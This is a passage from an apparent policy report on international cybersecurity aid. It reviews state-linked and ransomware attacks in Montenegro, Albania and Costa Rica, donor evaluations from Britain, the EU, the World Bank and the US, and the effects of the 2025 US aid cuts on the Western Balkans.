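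The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Montenegrin government infrastructure* (2022) lists severe harm to electricity, water and transport, but the news agency reported only a high risk to such systems. The news agency's account fits better with the infection of 150 workstations in state offices.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sent a team on 27 August, according to CyberScoop, and NATO said that its experts were in touch and that allies were giving support. The Record's *FBI and French officials arrive in Montenegro to investigate ransomware attack* (2022) confirms that an FBI team was in Montenegro by 1 September. The French team set out about a week after the attack began, and the Americans were at work within twelve days. Although this was quick for governments, the help came far too late to affect anything except the recovery.

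The official explanation changed while the foreign teams were arriving. Montenegrin officials first blamed the Russian state. Dušan Polović, then head of the state cybersecurity service, said the malicious software would have cost between $100,000 and $2.5 million on the dark web, according to ASIS International's *Cyberattack Hits Montenegro's Government and Critical Infrastructure* (2022). Officials took this price as a sign of state backing, but it is weak evidence because the Cuba gang could have paid for the software itself. The FBI had estimated that the gang earned at least $43.9 million in ransoms, according to The Record's *Montenegro struggles to recover from cyberattack that officials blame on Russia* (2022).

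On 31 August Dukaj blamed the Cuba gang. Officials later described the attackers as a Russian-speaking gang that the Kremlin tends to leave alone as long as it does not attack Russia's allies. The Council on Foreign Relations still names Russia as the suspected sponsor.

It is also unclear what the gang took. It claimed to have financial documents, tax records and correspondence with bank employees, but the download button on its page did not seem to work when SecurityWeek checked. The authorities said citizens' personal data was safe. Neither the FBI nor the French agency appears to have published a report on how the attackers got in, and without one Montenegro's neighbours could learn little from the attack.

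### Tirana, June 2025

In November 2024, specialists from Albania's National Cyber Security Authority inspected the systems of Tirana's city government and found three weak points. They emailed the city to say that three software frameworks needed updating. Politiko's *The warned cyberattack on Tirana Municipality brings back security concerns* quotes the authority's director, Igli Tafa, as saying the city did nothing. Homeland Justice attacked the city government on 20 June 2025.

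The attack took down more than 50 city services and disabled servers and more than 2,726 computers. Residents waited longer for travel documents and licences, and parents had trouble registering children for nursery, according to teiss. The city's website was still offline on the evening of 23 June, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian hacker group reportedly behind Albania cyber attack* (2025). By 25 June the authority had helped to restore 22 services, including tax payments.

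Tirana's acting mayor, Anuela Ristani, said no data was lost and only 10 of the city's 80 servers were under observation, according to Euronews Albania's *Cyberattack on Tirana Municipality, Ristani*. The attackers claimed to have copied data and wiped servers, according to The Record's *Iran-linked cyberattack reportedly disrupts public services in Albania’s capital*. They also published a list of passwords, which Albanian security expert Besmir Semanaj took as proof that the city ignored basic security practices.

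Officials and independent experts disagreed about how skilled the attackers were. Tafa called the attack much more sophisticated than those of 2022 because the attackers had used a genuine, licensed driver (a small program that lets software control hardware) that Microsoft's systems accepted. But the wiper of July 2022 had also relied on a legitimate commercial driver, so the method was not new. Another Albanian engineer, Erion Demiri, did not think the attack was very sophisticated. He noted that the group had posted the passwords and then deleted them. Tafa had a reason to stress both the attackers' skill and the city's neglect, because both draw attention away from the authority.

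Semanaj (2025), in *Albanian cybersecurity gala*, also accused the authority of saying too little and of trying to limit public information and independent criticism. Secrecy is often justified during an attack, but months later it mostly prevents other city governments from checking whether they have the same vulnerabilities.

### Other attacks up to the end of 2026

Homeland Justice also attacked the Albanian parliament's email and claimed to have months of members' correspondence. According to Alfapress, the authority, the police and the defence ministry's cyber command responded, foreign partners gave technical support, and the Security Council met urgently.

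The authority recorded 14.6 million attempted cyberattacks on Albania between January and June 2026, or 56 a minute, but did not say whether any of them led to a serious breach (Albanian Daily News' *Albania Records More Than 14.6 Million Cyberattack Attempts* (2026)). In November, deputy prime minister Albana Koçiu gave a figure of 32 million for nine months (24 Orë's *Koçiu* (2026)). If both figures count the same thing, the rate more than doubled in the third quarter, to about 130 a minute. The increase could reflect more attacks, new sensors or a single noisy scanner. A year earlier, Tafa had said that Albanian institutions repelled 14 attacks in six months, so the two ways of counting give totals that differ by a factor of about a million.

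24 Orë's *Dukaj* (2026) reports that Dukaj, still Montenegro's minister, told a conference in October 2026 that attacks were happening at that moment and would continue because of elections and EU accession. Portal Analitika's *Dukaj* (2026) reports that on 4 November the minister said attackers had hit some state institutions' systems and the government was analysing the consequences. It is not yet clear how the attackers got in or how much damage they did.

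### Did detection and recovery improve?

| Attack | Time inside before discovery | What stopped working | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania, July 2022 | About 14 months | Government websites and online services | Almost four weeks, with 11 services still down |
| Albania, September 2022 | Not public | Border-control system | Just over a day at the airport |
| Montenegro, August 2022 | Not public | Government websites; 150 infected workstations | More than about 20 days |
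| Tirana, June 2025 | Not public | More than 50 city services; over 2,726 computers | 22 services within five days |
| Montenegro, November 2026 | Not public | Part of state institutions' systems | Not public |

The first column matters most for judging the aid, but it has a figure for only one attack. Without knowing how long the Tirana attackers had access, nobody can say whether Albania has become better at finding intruders.

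Tirana restored about two in five services in five days, which looks faster than Albania's recovery from the 2022 attack. But a city is much smaller than a state, and it isn't known how many national services were back five days into that attack. The authority was ready to help the city at once, whereas in 2022 Albania had to bring in much of its expertise during the crisis. That is probably an improvement, though the evidence comes mainly from the authority.

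Tafa's 14 repelled attacks would be the strongest sign of progress if the authority had explained what it counted as an attack. Ristani described the Tirana attack as one of 15 in the same six months, which looks like Tafa's 14 plus the one that succeeded. Stopping 14 of 15 attacks would be impressive if the attackers were like those of 2022, but not if the attacks were automated scans.

Even if an improvement were proven, donors would not be responsible for all of it. Tafa told BIRN, the news network that first ran the Politiko story, that public institutions had invested more than $35 million in cybersecurity, banks $32 million and energy companies about $10 million. The EU's software for Albania cost a tiny fraction of that. Most of the money was Albanian, though foreign advice may have helped Albania spend it well.

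### Which ordinary measures would have helped?

| Attack | Measures that would have stopped or shortened it | Had earlier programmes funded them? |
|---|---|---|
| Albania, July 2022 | Patching the SharePoint server; a second login check on the VPN; alerts on large mail transfers; offline backups | Apparently not. The best-known projects helped to plan a CERT, train police and review policy |
| Albania, September 2022 | Replacing all stolen passwords and closing the routes used in July | Only emergency help, which was still under way |
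| Montenegro, August 2022 | Offline backups and separate networks for each ministry; patching or login checks if they covered the way in, which is not public | Partly. American experts had worked on the networks, but the government had no permanent SOC |
| Tirana, June 2025 | Updating three frameworks; strong, unique passwords with a second login check | Finding vulnerabilities, yes, at the national authority. Fixing them in the city, apparently not |
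| Montenegro, November 2026 | Unknown | The government SOC opened in 2024, but its part in this attack is not public |

Patching would have closed the hole the attackers used to enter Albanian systems in 2021, but it might not have kept Iran out for good, since one of the four groups was probing Albanian systems and a state can keep looking for another server. Monitoring would have given the defenders more chances to catch the attackers. CISA and the FBI advise watching for several gigabytes leaving a mail server, and an alert when the mail theft began in October 2021 would have come nine months before the destruction. The defenders might also have noticed a new account with the right to read everyone's mail. Because the attackers deleted records on the machines they controlled, the defenders would have needed copies stored elsewhere.

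None of this is expensive compared with four weeks without online services, but it requires people to check the alerts. Donors helping Albania set up institutions could reasonably have expected someone else to handle Microsoft's updates.

Tirana is the more uncomfortable case for donors because their help had changed by 2025. EU projects had given Albania's authority a vulnerability scanner. It isn't public whether its inspectors used the scanner in Tirana, but they did find the weak points. Nobody made the city install the updates, and its systems went down. Tafa said that many institutions outside the critical sectors lack the budget or staff to protect themselves. Another scanner would do little for them, but a technician who could spend a week at each city hall might help a lot.

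It is also uncertain whether the attackers got in through the three outdated frameworks. Tafa implied that they did, but no technical report on the attack appears to be public.

### Which stage would AI have shortened?

The attackers stayed in the Albanian government's network for 14 months because nobody was watching it closely and they had no reason to hurry while they were reading its mail. AI did not cause the long stay, since they used a public vulnerability and common password-stealing tools. An attacker with AI agents could have stayed just as long and read more of the mail.

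AI could make the move from spying to destruction much faster. The attackers in Albania spent roughly May and June 2022 mapping the network and collecting passwords. In Anthropic's recent cases, AI agents did comparable work in hours. At that speed, Albania's defenders would have lost most of their last opportunity to notice the intrusion.

The worst loss would be in the final phase. Wiping took about eight hours, partly because someone connected to each machine in turn, and the delay gave AKSHI time to disconnect the rest. AI agents working in parallel could wipe the machines in far less time. A model would probably also have caught the missing backslash that kept the script from deleting the restore copies.

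Allied teams that arrive after a week are too late to help against attacks that fast. Albania saved most of its systems by disconnecting, a decision that requires someone who is awake and authorised to make it. The attacks of July and September 2022 and June 2025 all began on a Friday, as did the theft that the Cuba gang claimed in Montenegro. Albania's authority now says it monitors threats around the clock, which is the right approach if the person on duty on a Friday night can also order a ministry offline.

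## What do evaluations from other regions show?

Donors have published more reviews of their work in Africa, Asia and Latin America than of their work in the Western Balkans. Most programmes delivered the courses, exercises and guidance that donors had paid for. The reviews contain much less evidence that recipients became harder to attack, and none compares countries that received help with similar countries that did not. The closest study of whether this kind of spending works is about local councils in England. Nearly all the projects ended before attackers began using AI to carry out whole stages of an intrusion, so the reviews can show whether aid builds working institutions but not how those institutions cope with faster attackers.

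### Britain's £10 million in five countries

The Digital Access Programme was a British effort to get more people online safely in Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. It cost £59 million over four years, according to SDDirect, a consultancy that worked on it. The cybersecurity part had £10 million and ran for two years from October 2020. KPMG, the consulting firm that managed that part, also wrote the closing report, *UK Government's Global Digital Access Programme (DAP)* (2022), which describes 16 projects and calls them together Britain's largest ever cyber capacity building project abroad.

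SDDirect says the programme scored A+ in its June 2021 annual review. That score covers the whole £59 million programme, and its cybersecurity projects were only eight months old at the time.

The largest gap between plan and delivery was in South Africa. The contractors designed a one-day course on the country's Cybercrimes Act for all 150,950 police officers and recruits. By the closing report, they had taught just over 2,300 of them, or 1.5%. KPMG later wrote that it had helped to train more than 150,000. Both figures could be right if the police went on teaching the course themselves, which was the purpose of also training trainers. But Britain was still paying to train South African recruits and trainers in 2023/24, so the handover was probably incomplete.

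The officers who took the course reported that their knowledge had risen by 30% to 62%, depending on the subject. The police had wanted help because of a backlog of cases involving cybercrime or digital evidence. The closing report does not cover whether that backlog shrank, which would have been a better test than officers' own ratings of their knowledge after a day in class.

Some projects came closer to changing how institutions work. In late 2021, South Africa's national CERT, its counterparts in banking and telecommunications, and the central bank practised responding to three simulated incidents, and the government received a list of recommended changes the following March. Indonesia's financial regulator tested draft security rules on eight banks and revised the rules based on the results. KPMG credits that trial with protecting the banking data of 180 million people, but assessing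 a bank protects its customers only if the bank then fixes the problems found.

The programme also produced a lessons report, *London conference on Cyber Resilience* (2023), by Chatham House, a London think tank that had belonged to KPMG's consortium. The report is based on a two-day meeting in November 2022, which the foreign ministry supported and in which KPMG was a partner. People who ran the programme know best what went wrong day to day, so their advice on planning the next one is useful, but they were unlikely to judge their own programme a waste of money.

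### The annual reviews

The British government reviews its programmes every year and publishes summaries. Reviewers score outputs from 1 (low) to 4 (high) and rate outcomes on a colour scale from red to green.

The UK government's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (21/22)* covers 40 projects around the world. Reviewers rated public attitudes to security and the capacity of police and courts green, and the protection of critical infrastructure amber. Efforts to persuade private companies to build security into their work were off track. The programme also supported an INTERPOL operation that led to 11 arrests in Nigeria. The reviewers recommended running fewer projects, each with a clear link to one outcome.

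The Global Cyber Programme replaced it in April 2022. The UK government published two reviews of the new programme, the *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (22/23)* and the *CSSF Annual Review (23/24)*. A separate programme for Africa took over the work in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. KPMG's *Africa Cyber Programme* (2023) puts its budget at £3 million from October 2022 to March 2024, while the UK government's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)* gives £4.5 million for 2023/24 alone. The higher figure may include the programme's work with INTERPOL and the African Union.

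| Year | Programme | Spending | Output score | Outcome rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | Cyber & Tech Security Programme | £13.4m | 3 | Amber |
| 2022/23 | Global Cyber Programme | £4.9m | 3 | Amber |
| 2023/24 | Global Cyber Programme | £8.1m | 4 | Amber |
| 2023/24 | Africa Cyber Programme | £4.5m | 4 | Amber |

Outputs improved to the top score while outcomes stayed at amber, roughly as one would expect from programmes that deliver their courses reliably but have trouble showing what the courses changed. The scores are also generous. In the Africa review, the reviewers gave all eleven outputs a 4, although they wrote that the programme had achieved "almost all" of them.

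### What a change story can and cannot show

From 2022 the British programmes were evaluated using outcome harvesting. Evaluators look for changes that have already happened, such as a ministry adopting a new policy, and work backwards to judge how much the programme contributed, whereas most evaluations check whether a programme reached a set target. They write up each change as a "change story" and rate the programme's contribution. The method suits cyber capacity building fairly well, because nobody can predict which of a dozen workshops will lead a government to act. In Oman, for example, a British-funded centre helped to develop a framework of cybersecurity jobs and skills, which the Ministry of Labour then adopted.

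Turning stories into a rating is harder. The Global Cyber Programme had no defined criteria for success in its first year, so the UK government's reviewer matched each of the six available stories to an intended outcome. The reviewer rated outcomes with at least one story amber or amber-green, and those with none amber-red or red. A single change in one country could therefore raise the rating of an outcome meant to cover several continents. The reviewer recognised this problem and asked the programme to decide how many stories would be enough and how important they had to be.

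The next year's 11 stories came from a narrow base. Three were about Oman, two about the Accra conference and two about awareness campaigns that included Rwanda. Only two dealt directly with attacks or crime. According to one of these, the Shadowserver Foundation's threat reports shortened the time that vulnerabilities in a type of network device stayed open. This kind of result matters most now that AI can turn a patch into an exploit within a day. Yet the same UK government review recommended hiring an outside expert to check what the programme had bought from Shadowserver in the last quarter of the year and how it related to impact. The programme had spent £1.065 million on these purchases, about 13% of annual spending.

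Because evaluators look for changes, they cannot say how many recipients changed nothing. They also rely on judgement about what would have happened anyway. Oman, for example, might have adopted a similar framework without British help. Evaluators usually address this by comparing recipients with a similar group that got no help, measuring both before and after in the same way. The British programmes had no comparison group, and most had no earlier measurement. In 2024 reviewers were still recommending that projects assess recipients' capacity at the beginning and the end.

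### Cyber4Dev and the World Bank

The EU's Cyber4Dev project lasted longer than any of the British ones. Capacity4dev's *Cyber Resilience for Development (Cyber4Dev)* (2023) gives its budget as €11.05 million from December 2017 to January 2024. NI-CO, a Northern Irish public body, ran it with agencies from Estonia, Britain and the Netherlands. Cybil Portal's *EU Cyber Resilience for Development (Cyber4Dev)* describes work on policy and strategy, incident response, and networks of experts, and lists nine priority countries and some associates. Each priority country therefore received at most about €200,000 a year, less than each Balkan state's share of Cyber Balkans.

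Neither entry reports results. Cyber4Dev's stated objective was to increase countries' resilience so that their citizens could enjoy the benefits of an open and secure internet, which gives an evaluator very little to test. Six years was long enough to see whether the CERTs it advised kept their staff and handled more incidents, and a short public report on both would have helped the designers of later EU projects.

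The World Bank (2025) reports that it supported 64 countries with $250 million in financing and $20 million in grants between 2013 and 2023, an average of about $4 million per country over the decade.

Bhutan, with fewer than 800,000 people, is the closest in size to Montenegro. The Bank helped set up its national CERT between 2015 and 2018, and by 2023 the team had handled around 1,200 incidents, or about three a week. In the Kyrgyz Republic, the ITU bought the equipment for a government CERT and the Bank ran 13 workshops. In Bangladesh, the government CERT resolves 70% of reported incidents within two hours. This is the only response time in any of these reviews, and it is the right sort of measure, but it leaves out unreported incidents. It also doesn't account for differences in difficulty, since closing a ticket about a suspicious email takes much less work than removing an intruder.

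Ghana has the strongest result. The Bank began with a team of three civil servants in 2014, and the country now has a cybersecurity authority with more than 100 salaried staff. The public has used its contact point for reporting cybercrime more than 50,000 times. The Bank also cites Ghana's rise from 86th to 43rd in the ITU's ranking between 2017 and 2021, but the growth in staff is better evidence of lasting change.

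The Bank chose these cases to illustrate its success, and the page does not discuss any failed projects. The Bank also cites FIRST's finding that only 15 of 48 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had a working CERT in 2024, after a decade of support.

### What the United States learned about its own aid

In March 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that there had been no overall evaluation of US help to other countries in fighting cybercrime. Its two-year review of the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments drew on interviews with officials and a panel of outside experts. The departments cited many individual successes, such as countries joining treaties, and State planned to evaluate one regional training centre for digital forensics. GAO warned that without a wider evaluation the overall results "will likely remain unknown", and it asked the State Department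 to carry one out.

The department finished an evaluation in June 2025, and GAO has closed the recommendation. According to GAO's summary, the evaluation covered projects active between 2019 and 2023 and found significant progress on three of four goals, including getting partner countries to adopt cybercrime laws and join treaties and information-sharing networks. Arrests, seizures, prosecutions and convictions had increased in some priority countries, but progress on enforcement was less even, and the evaluators focused on how to improve it.

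This goes further than the British reviews, since a conviction requires police, prosecutors and a judge all to change what they do. However, the evaluation covered only one State Department programme, so it did not answer GAO's original question about the three departments together. The department had also planned it as an internal exercise, with one of its own social scientists working alongside the programme's staff.

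Nigeria's case shows why credit is hard to assign. State Department officials told GAO that Nigeria's 2022 accession to the Budapest Convention was an example of the impact of American diplomacy and technical assistance. Strictly speaking, accession is an outcome rather than an impact. Britain was also paying for Nigerian police and judges to learn about digital evidence during the same years, so both donors can truthfully say they helped.

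### Costa Rica

Costa Rica received much of its help after the 2022 cyberattacks, and its government and donors have published enough to show what happened next. Lostri and Wood (2023) reconstructed the attacks in *The Role of International Assistance in Cyber Incident Response*, partly from an interview with Jorge Mora Flores, then the country's director of digital governance.

Conti, a Russia-based ransomware gang, got into Costa Rican government systems on 11 April 2022. The science and technology ministry, which ran the national CERT, learned of the attack six days later, after finding the gang's announcement on the dark web. The finance ministry had been dealing with it for days without telling the science ministry. Conti encrypted the finance ministry's data, disabled the tax and customs systems and demanded $10 million. The attack affected 27 public bodies, nine of them severely.

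Countries that already had a relationship with Costa Rica helped quickly. Under an existing agreement, Spain donated 100,000 licences for anti-ransomware software and sent a technical team. Israel supplied intelligence, and the United States gave technical support and offered up to $10 million for information on Conti's leaders. Cisco and Microsoft provided free tools.

By 8 May, when a new president took office and declared a national emergency, officials thought the worst was over. But on 31 May a second gang, Hive, used stolen passwords to attack the social security fund, which runs the public health service. According to local reports, 759 of its 1,500 servers were affected. Mora Flores thought the change of government had interrupted the response and given the criminals an opportunity. Services at the finance ministry and the fund were unavailable for more than two months. By June the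 government had spent over $24 million on the response, and eight months after the first attack it had still not restored everything.

In March 2023 the United States promised Costa Rica $25 million, about as much as the response to the cyberattack had already cost. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* (2023) said the money would pay for a national security operations center and protection for government systems. Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023) described the aid as a precedent for helping allies attacked from abroad. A month earlier, the American ambassador to Albania had spoken of $50 million for that country's recovery.

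Costa Rica's next big test came on 27 November 2024, when ransomware struck RECOPE, the state company that imports and distributes the country's fuel. It was the second attack on a major public institution that month, according to The Tico Times' *Major Cyberattack Disrupts Costa Rica RECOPE Digital Systems* (2024). Costa Rica recovered from the attack rather than repelling it, though American and Costa Rican officials have presented the outcome as a success. In The Record's *Costa Rica refinery cyberattack was first deployment for new US response program*, the minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said that the gang RansomHub had got in through a fraudulent email and stayed in RECOPE's network for "several months". RECOPE kept selling fuel, but processed payments by hand for days, and tankers had to queue.

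The recovery went well. A State Department team with specialists from two private companies was working in San José about 36 hours after the request, stayed for roughly ten days and continued remotely until mid-December. It helped RECOPE remove the intruders, restore data from backups and reconnect its systems. By contrast, the American hunt-forward team in Albania had left its hosts to remove the intruders. The Costa Rican operation cost about $500,000, and the country refused to pay the $5 million ransom.

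RECOPE was back to normal within days, while the worst-hit bodies in 2022 took more than two months. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the 2022 attacks hit 27 public bodies and this one hit a single company. Bogantes Zamora gave much of the credit to Costa Rica's own measures, especially copying important data to separate servers. Twenty months after the United States announced funding for a national SOC, an intruder could still spend months undetected inside the national fuel company. It isn't public whether the new monitoring covered RECOPE.

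Costa Rica has continued to build its cybersecurity capacity since then. MICITT's *Memoria 2025-2026*, the science and technology ministry's annual report, describes a permanent cybersecurity directorate of 21 people, whose creation helped the government end the state of emergency. Ministries and essential public services have received security tools through the American project, although the ministry was still reviewing the undisbursed remainder of the aid. The ministry says it now detects and contains attacks faster, but it does not publish detection or containment times. EU-funded equipment for the SOC and the national CERT started to arrive in March 2026, according to *Costa Rica strengthens its cybersecurity with support from the European Union* (2026) by FIAP, the Spanish public foundation leading the EU project. A month earlier, FIAP had written in *Costa Rica strengthens its capabilities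 against cyber threats* (2026) that the country still had gaps in its preparedness.

### A closer study in England

England's Local Digital programme spent £74.6 million on councils' technology and security between 2018 and 2025. The *Local Digital programme evaluation* (2026), which the local government ministry (MHCLG) commissioned from outside firms, is more thorough than any public evaluation of cyber aid. The evaluators held 130 interviews, analysed spending and council data, and calculated whether each part of the programme was worth its cost.

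The most successful part was Cyber Support, which gave £19.9 million to 192 councils, about £104,000 each. The ministry worked with each council to identify its most serious weaknesses and write a plan for fixing them. Councils then reported on their progress, a follow-up that was missing in Tirana. By January 2025 they had reduced 83% of the risks in their plans.

To value the result in money, the evaluators modelled the losses that councils can expect from attacks. The basic calculation multiplies the yearly chance of an attack by its cost. If a council has a 5% chance each year of an attack that would cost £3 million, its expected loss is £150,000 a year. If the plan lowers the chance to 3%, the expected loss falls to £90,000, a saving of £60,000. The evaluators estimated the saving across all 192 councils at £11 million a year, or about £57,000 each. They projected benefits of £63.8 million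 over ten years, 2.2 times the cost.

The answer depends on probabilities that nobody observes directly. The ministry commissioned the evaluation in April 2023, a month after the last Cyber Support grants, when it was too late to collect baseline data or set up a control group. The evaluators' favourable findings are more believable because they also published unfavourable ones, including an estimate that the programme as a whole returned only £0.84 for each pound spent. Training raised participants' confidence but rarely changed how their councils worked.

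Even a control group might not have settled whether Cyber Support prevented attacks. If one council in ten suffers a serious attack each year and the support halves that risk, about five of 100 supported councils would suffer one, compared with about ten of 100 unsupported councils. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five, so the evaluators could not be confident that the support had caused it. Comparing how quickly the two groups install urgent patches would work far better, because this can be measured for every council or ministry throughout the year.

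### Which findings recur

The most common complaint is that funding is too short and changes too often. The UK government's reviewer wanted projects to last at least two years with few changes, and a year later reviewers found that late funding was still disrupting delivery. Members of GAO's expert panel complained about the lack of dedicated American funding. Programme managers naturally like longer contracts, and none of the reviews tested whether long projects do better than short ones. Ghana, which received nine years of support, is the best example in favour of long projects, but there is little public evidence of what Cyber4Dev achieved in six years.

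Reviewers of both the British and the English programmes also wanted fewer projects, each with narrower aims. The English evidence is more persuasive, because Cyber Support's specific plans produced much more for the money than the programme's broader digital projects.

Local ownership comes up often but means different things. The UK government's reviewers of the Africa programme suggested hiring local suppliers directly, mainly to save money. In England, councils did not want to maintain software that others had built, and only 7 of 61 funded digital projects spread beyond the councils that started them. In DCAF's work in the Balkans, the issue was who controls a CERT's development plan. All three cases support the idea that a recipient should be able to run what a project leaves behind, though buying from a local firm does not guarantee that it can.

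Staff turnover is prominent in GAO's work and in findings from the Balkans, but absent from the lessons in the British annual reviews. This is probably because a review written at the end of the financial year can report how many people a project trained, but most of those who will leave have not left yet.

The evidence on private companies is more limited. Only the UK government's 2021/22 review rated work with them separately, and it judged that work off track. Companies mattered in Costa Rica, where they donated software in 2022 and supplied some of the specialists who helped RECOPE, but that was emergency work.

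The evidence for signing agreements in advance comes from a single article, in which Lostri and Wood describe two cases. An existing agreement let Spain help Costa Rica quickly in 2022. Vanuatu relied on its partnership with Australia, whose experts were helping to rebuild the government's network within about a week of the attack. By the end of that month, Vanuatu had restored 70% of its servers. Two cases are limited evidence, but signing such an agreement costs a small state almost nothing.

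## What happens when donor money stops?

An agreement signed in advance helps only as long as the partner honours it. In early 2025 the United States ended most of its cyber capacity building programmes within about two months. Governments in the Western Balkans lost projects they had planned around, and they had no right to object, because the contracts were between the US government and American companies. The visible damage is unfinished work. Nobody has published evidence that an attack succeeded because of the cuts.

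### The freeze and the end of USAID

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause on new foreign aid spending. By the end of that week Secretary of State Marco Rubio had also halted nearly all existing aid, including the State Department cyber bureau's (The Record's *Cyber diplomacy funding halted as US issues broad freeze on foreign aid*). The bureau's aid accounts had grown from $17 million to more than $90 million since 2022. It had been about to spend almost $35 million on new projects (The Record's *State Department cyber bureau preps funding blitz aimed at boosting allies' defenses*).

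The pause ended in USAID's closure. The administration cancelled about 83% of the agency's awards and dismissed nearly all of its 10,000 staff (Kenny and Collinson, 2026, *U.S. Foreign Assistance*). The surviving awards moved to the State Department on 1 July 2025.

The largest cyber contract to be cancelled was a five-year agreement with IBM worth up to $95 million. IBM was to help Albania, Kosovo, Moldova, Azerbaijan and other countries build SOCs, train specialists and protect critical infrastructure. USAID could also order IBM to send a response team within 72 hours of an incident, according to Washington Technology's *IBM contract for overseas cyber assistance canned amid USAID shutdown*. That would have been much faster than the help Montenegro received in 2022. IBM confirmed in late February 2025 that the contract was over. The Cybil Portal, a public database that donors use to see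 who is working where, still lists the programme as running until December 2028 (*Cybersecurity Protection and Response Program (CPR)*).

The cancelled cyber programmes had a headline value of more than $175 million, but that total is mostly promised money and overstates what recipients lost. The IBM contract accounts for over half of it, yet USAID had initially put in only $26 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US taps IBM for 5-year deal* (2024). Another cancelled contract, for emergency technical help to governments under cyber threat, was worth $19.5 million, of which USAID had already committed $18.1 million, according to its list of terminated awards (2025). A government that delayed hiring because it expected IBM's help would still have lost time.

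### Which American programmes survived

Help for Costa Rica continued because Rubio signed a waiver within weeks. The Cipher Brief attributes this to lobbying by Costa Rica's leaders and to the money coming from a new State Department cyber fund instead of USAID. The source of the money does not fully explain it, because the freeze shut down much of that same $50 million fund, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Trump’s Foreign Aid Freeze Could Set Back U.S. Cybersecurity*.

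The State Department also kept FALCON, which sends private specialists to countries that have just suffered an attack, and one USAID programme protecting Ukraine's government and infrastructure. A department spokesperson called FALCON crucial to America's economic and national security. Its teams arrive within days, the host government thanks them publicly, and American investigators see the attackers' tools. Training and legal advice, by contrast, take years to show results. Cyberattack exercises, help with moving national data to the cloud and work on data-privacy law all stopped.

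This is nearly the opposite of what past attacks would justify, because emergency teams arrive after the damage is done, while the cancelled programmes were meant to reduce it.

### What stopped in the Western Balkans

All six states took part in a USAID programme called Critical Infrastructure Digitalization and Resilience (CIDR), which covered eleven countries and had a budget of just under $30 million for October 2021 to September 2026 (DAI's *Critical Infrastructure Digitalization and Resilience*). The American contractor DAI ran the programme, which paid for penetration testing in Albania. VoxNews' *Trump defunds USAID programs in Albania, full list revealed* (2025) lists the full $30 million as terminated in Albania, but that was the budget for all eleven countries. The programme had about 18 months left when it was terminated. If DAI had been spending evenly, about $9 million remained,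 or roughly $800,000 per country.

Kosovo probably lost the most. CIDR had convened the working group that contributed to its 2023 cybersecurity law and was helping to design its first cybersecurity agency. A follow-on project for 2024 to 2029 was supposed to set up that agency, according to DAI's *Kosovo—Critical Infrastructure Resilience (CIR) Activity*. No termination notice appears to be public, but the project is very unlikely to have survived. Of 258 programmes under USAID's bureau for Europe and Eurasia, the administration kept only eleven in Ukraine and one in Bosnia and Herzegovina (Bohrn (2025), in *After USAID*). If the project ended, Kosovo lost American help in setting up the agency. Kosovo was also one of the countries named in the IBM contract.

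Montenegro lost less because it was only a possible later addition to the IBM contract. North Macedonia's share of CIDR was about $2.7 million from the United States and $1 million from Britain over five years, and its national CERT was one of the partners (USAID 2024).

It is unclear whether any European donor took over a cancelled American cyber project in the region. The European Commission said in February 2025 that it would assess the impact once USAID's future was clear, according to AP's *Frozen USAID funding strands groups that support marginalized people*. The EU's own projects continued, and European money is coming in through the second phase of Cyber Balkans, the Podgorica centre and ENISA's new role. But these follow EU priorities, mainly its law and accession process, and none seems designed to replace cancelled American projects.

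Replacement money can be slow to arrive. Bohrn, who interviewed 35 officials, congressional staff and civil society figures, reports that USAID could redirect money within weeks, while the EU typically needed three to six months even in urgent cases. Bohrn studied democracy aid, but there is little reason to expect EU cyber projects to move faster. USAID's closure also took its public databases offline, so a European donor that wanted to continue its projects would have had trouble finding out where they stood.

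### American help in late 2026

American cyber aid continues, but it is smaller, less predictable and more openly tied to American interests. Congress set the 2026 foreign affairs budget about 16% below the level it had first approved for 2025, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Fiscal Year 2026 Foreign Affairs Appropriations, Explained*. The State Department has taken over the work without USAID's staff. In April 2025, GAO still listed hiring, expertise and unclear roles among the difficulties of the department's cyber bureau.

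In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, including the GFCE, the coordinating body the country had helped to found eleven years earlier (Federal Register (2026); MeriTalk's *White House Cuts Ties With GFCE Cyber Group*). The administration considered such bodies duplicative, inefficient and out of line with American priorities, according to ITIF's *America’s Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026). The complaint about duplication is fair, but leaving the forum where donors compare their plans is unlikely to reduce it.

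The United States has sent the Western Balkans conflicting signals about aid. A law of 18 December 2025 calls for options to improve support for the region's cybersecurity, and for any further help that Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia need (U.S. Code, *22 USC 10708*, 2025). *US strips millions in military aid from Europe and Mideast* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the State Department moved $52 million of military financing from North Macedonia, Slovakia, Tunisia and Iraq to four Latin American countries. That money buys weapons and other military equipment, so the loss to North Macedonia's cyber defence is probably small, but the transfer is a bad sign for anyone waiting for the law to produce a programme.

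The new grants are narrow. The US embassy in Tirana advertised *CyberNext*, a program to train young Albanians and professionals in cybersecurity and AI. The embassy describes it as consistent with "America First" foreign policy. A State Department competition from July 2026 is for projects against cybercrime that harms American communities and businesses (U.S. Department of State's *Global Cybercrime and Cryptocurrency Assessment and Intelligence Gathering* (2026)). Either grant could be useful to a Balkan state, but neither will pay for a SOC.

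### Britain's cut in 2022

Donors can cut cyber aid suddenly even when they remain committed to it. Britain planned to spend £13.8 million on its Global Cyber Programme in 2022/23, the programme's first year, but cut that by 59% to £5.6 million. The UK government attributes the cut to its response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. At the time of the review, it planned to spend £6.55 million the following year and £17.3 million the year after.

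Moving the money was defensible, since Ukraine's need was more urgent than almost anyone else's. Some countries could still apply to the new regional programmes that Britain set up in the same year. The reviewer counted the programme's ability to shift money and staff quickly among its achievements, but this flexibility also meant that projects for CERTs in countries that had become lower priorities shrank or never started. The review does not list the affected projects.

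The British and American cuts had very different motives, but the recipients did nothing to cause either. A government can meet every target and still lose its funding because of an election or a war elsewhere.

### How dependence builds up

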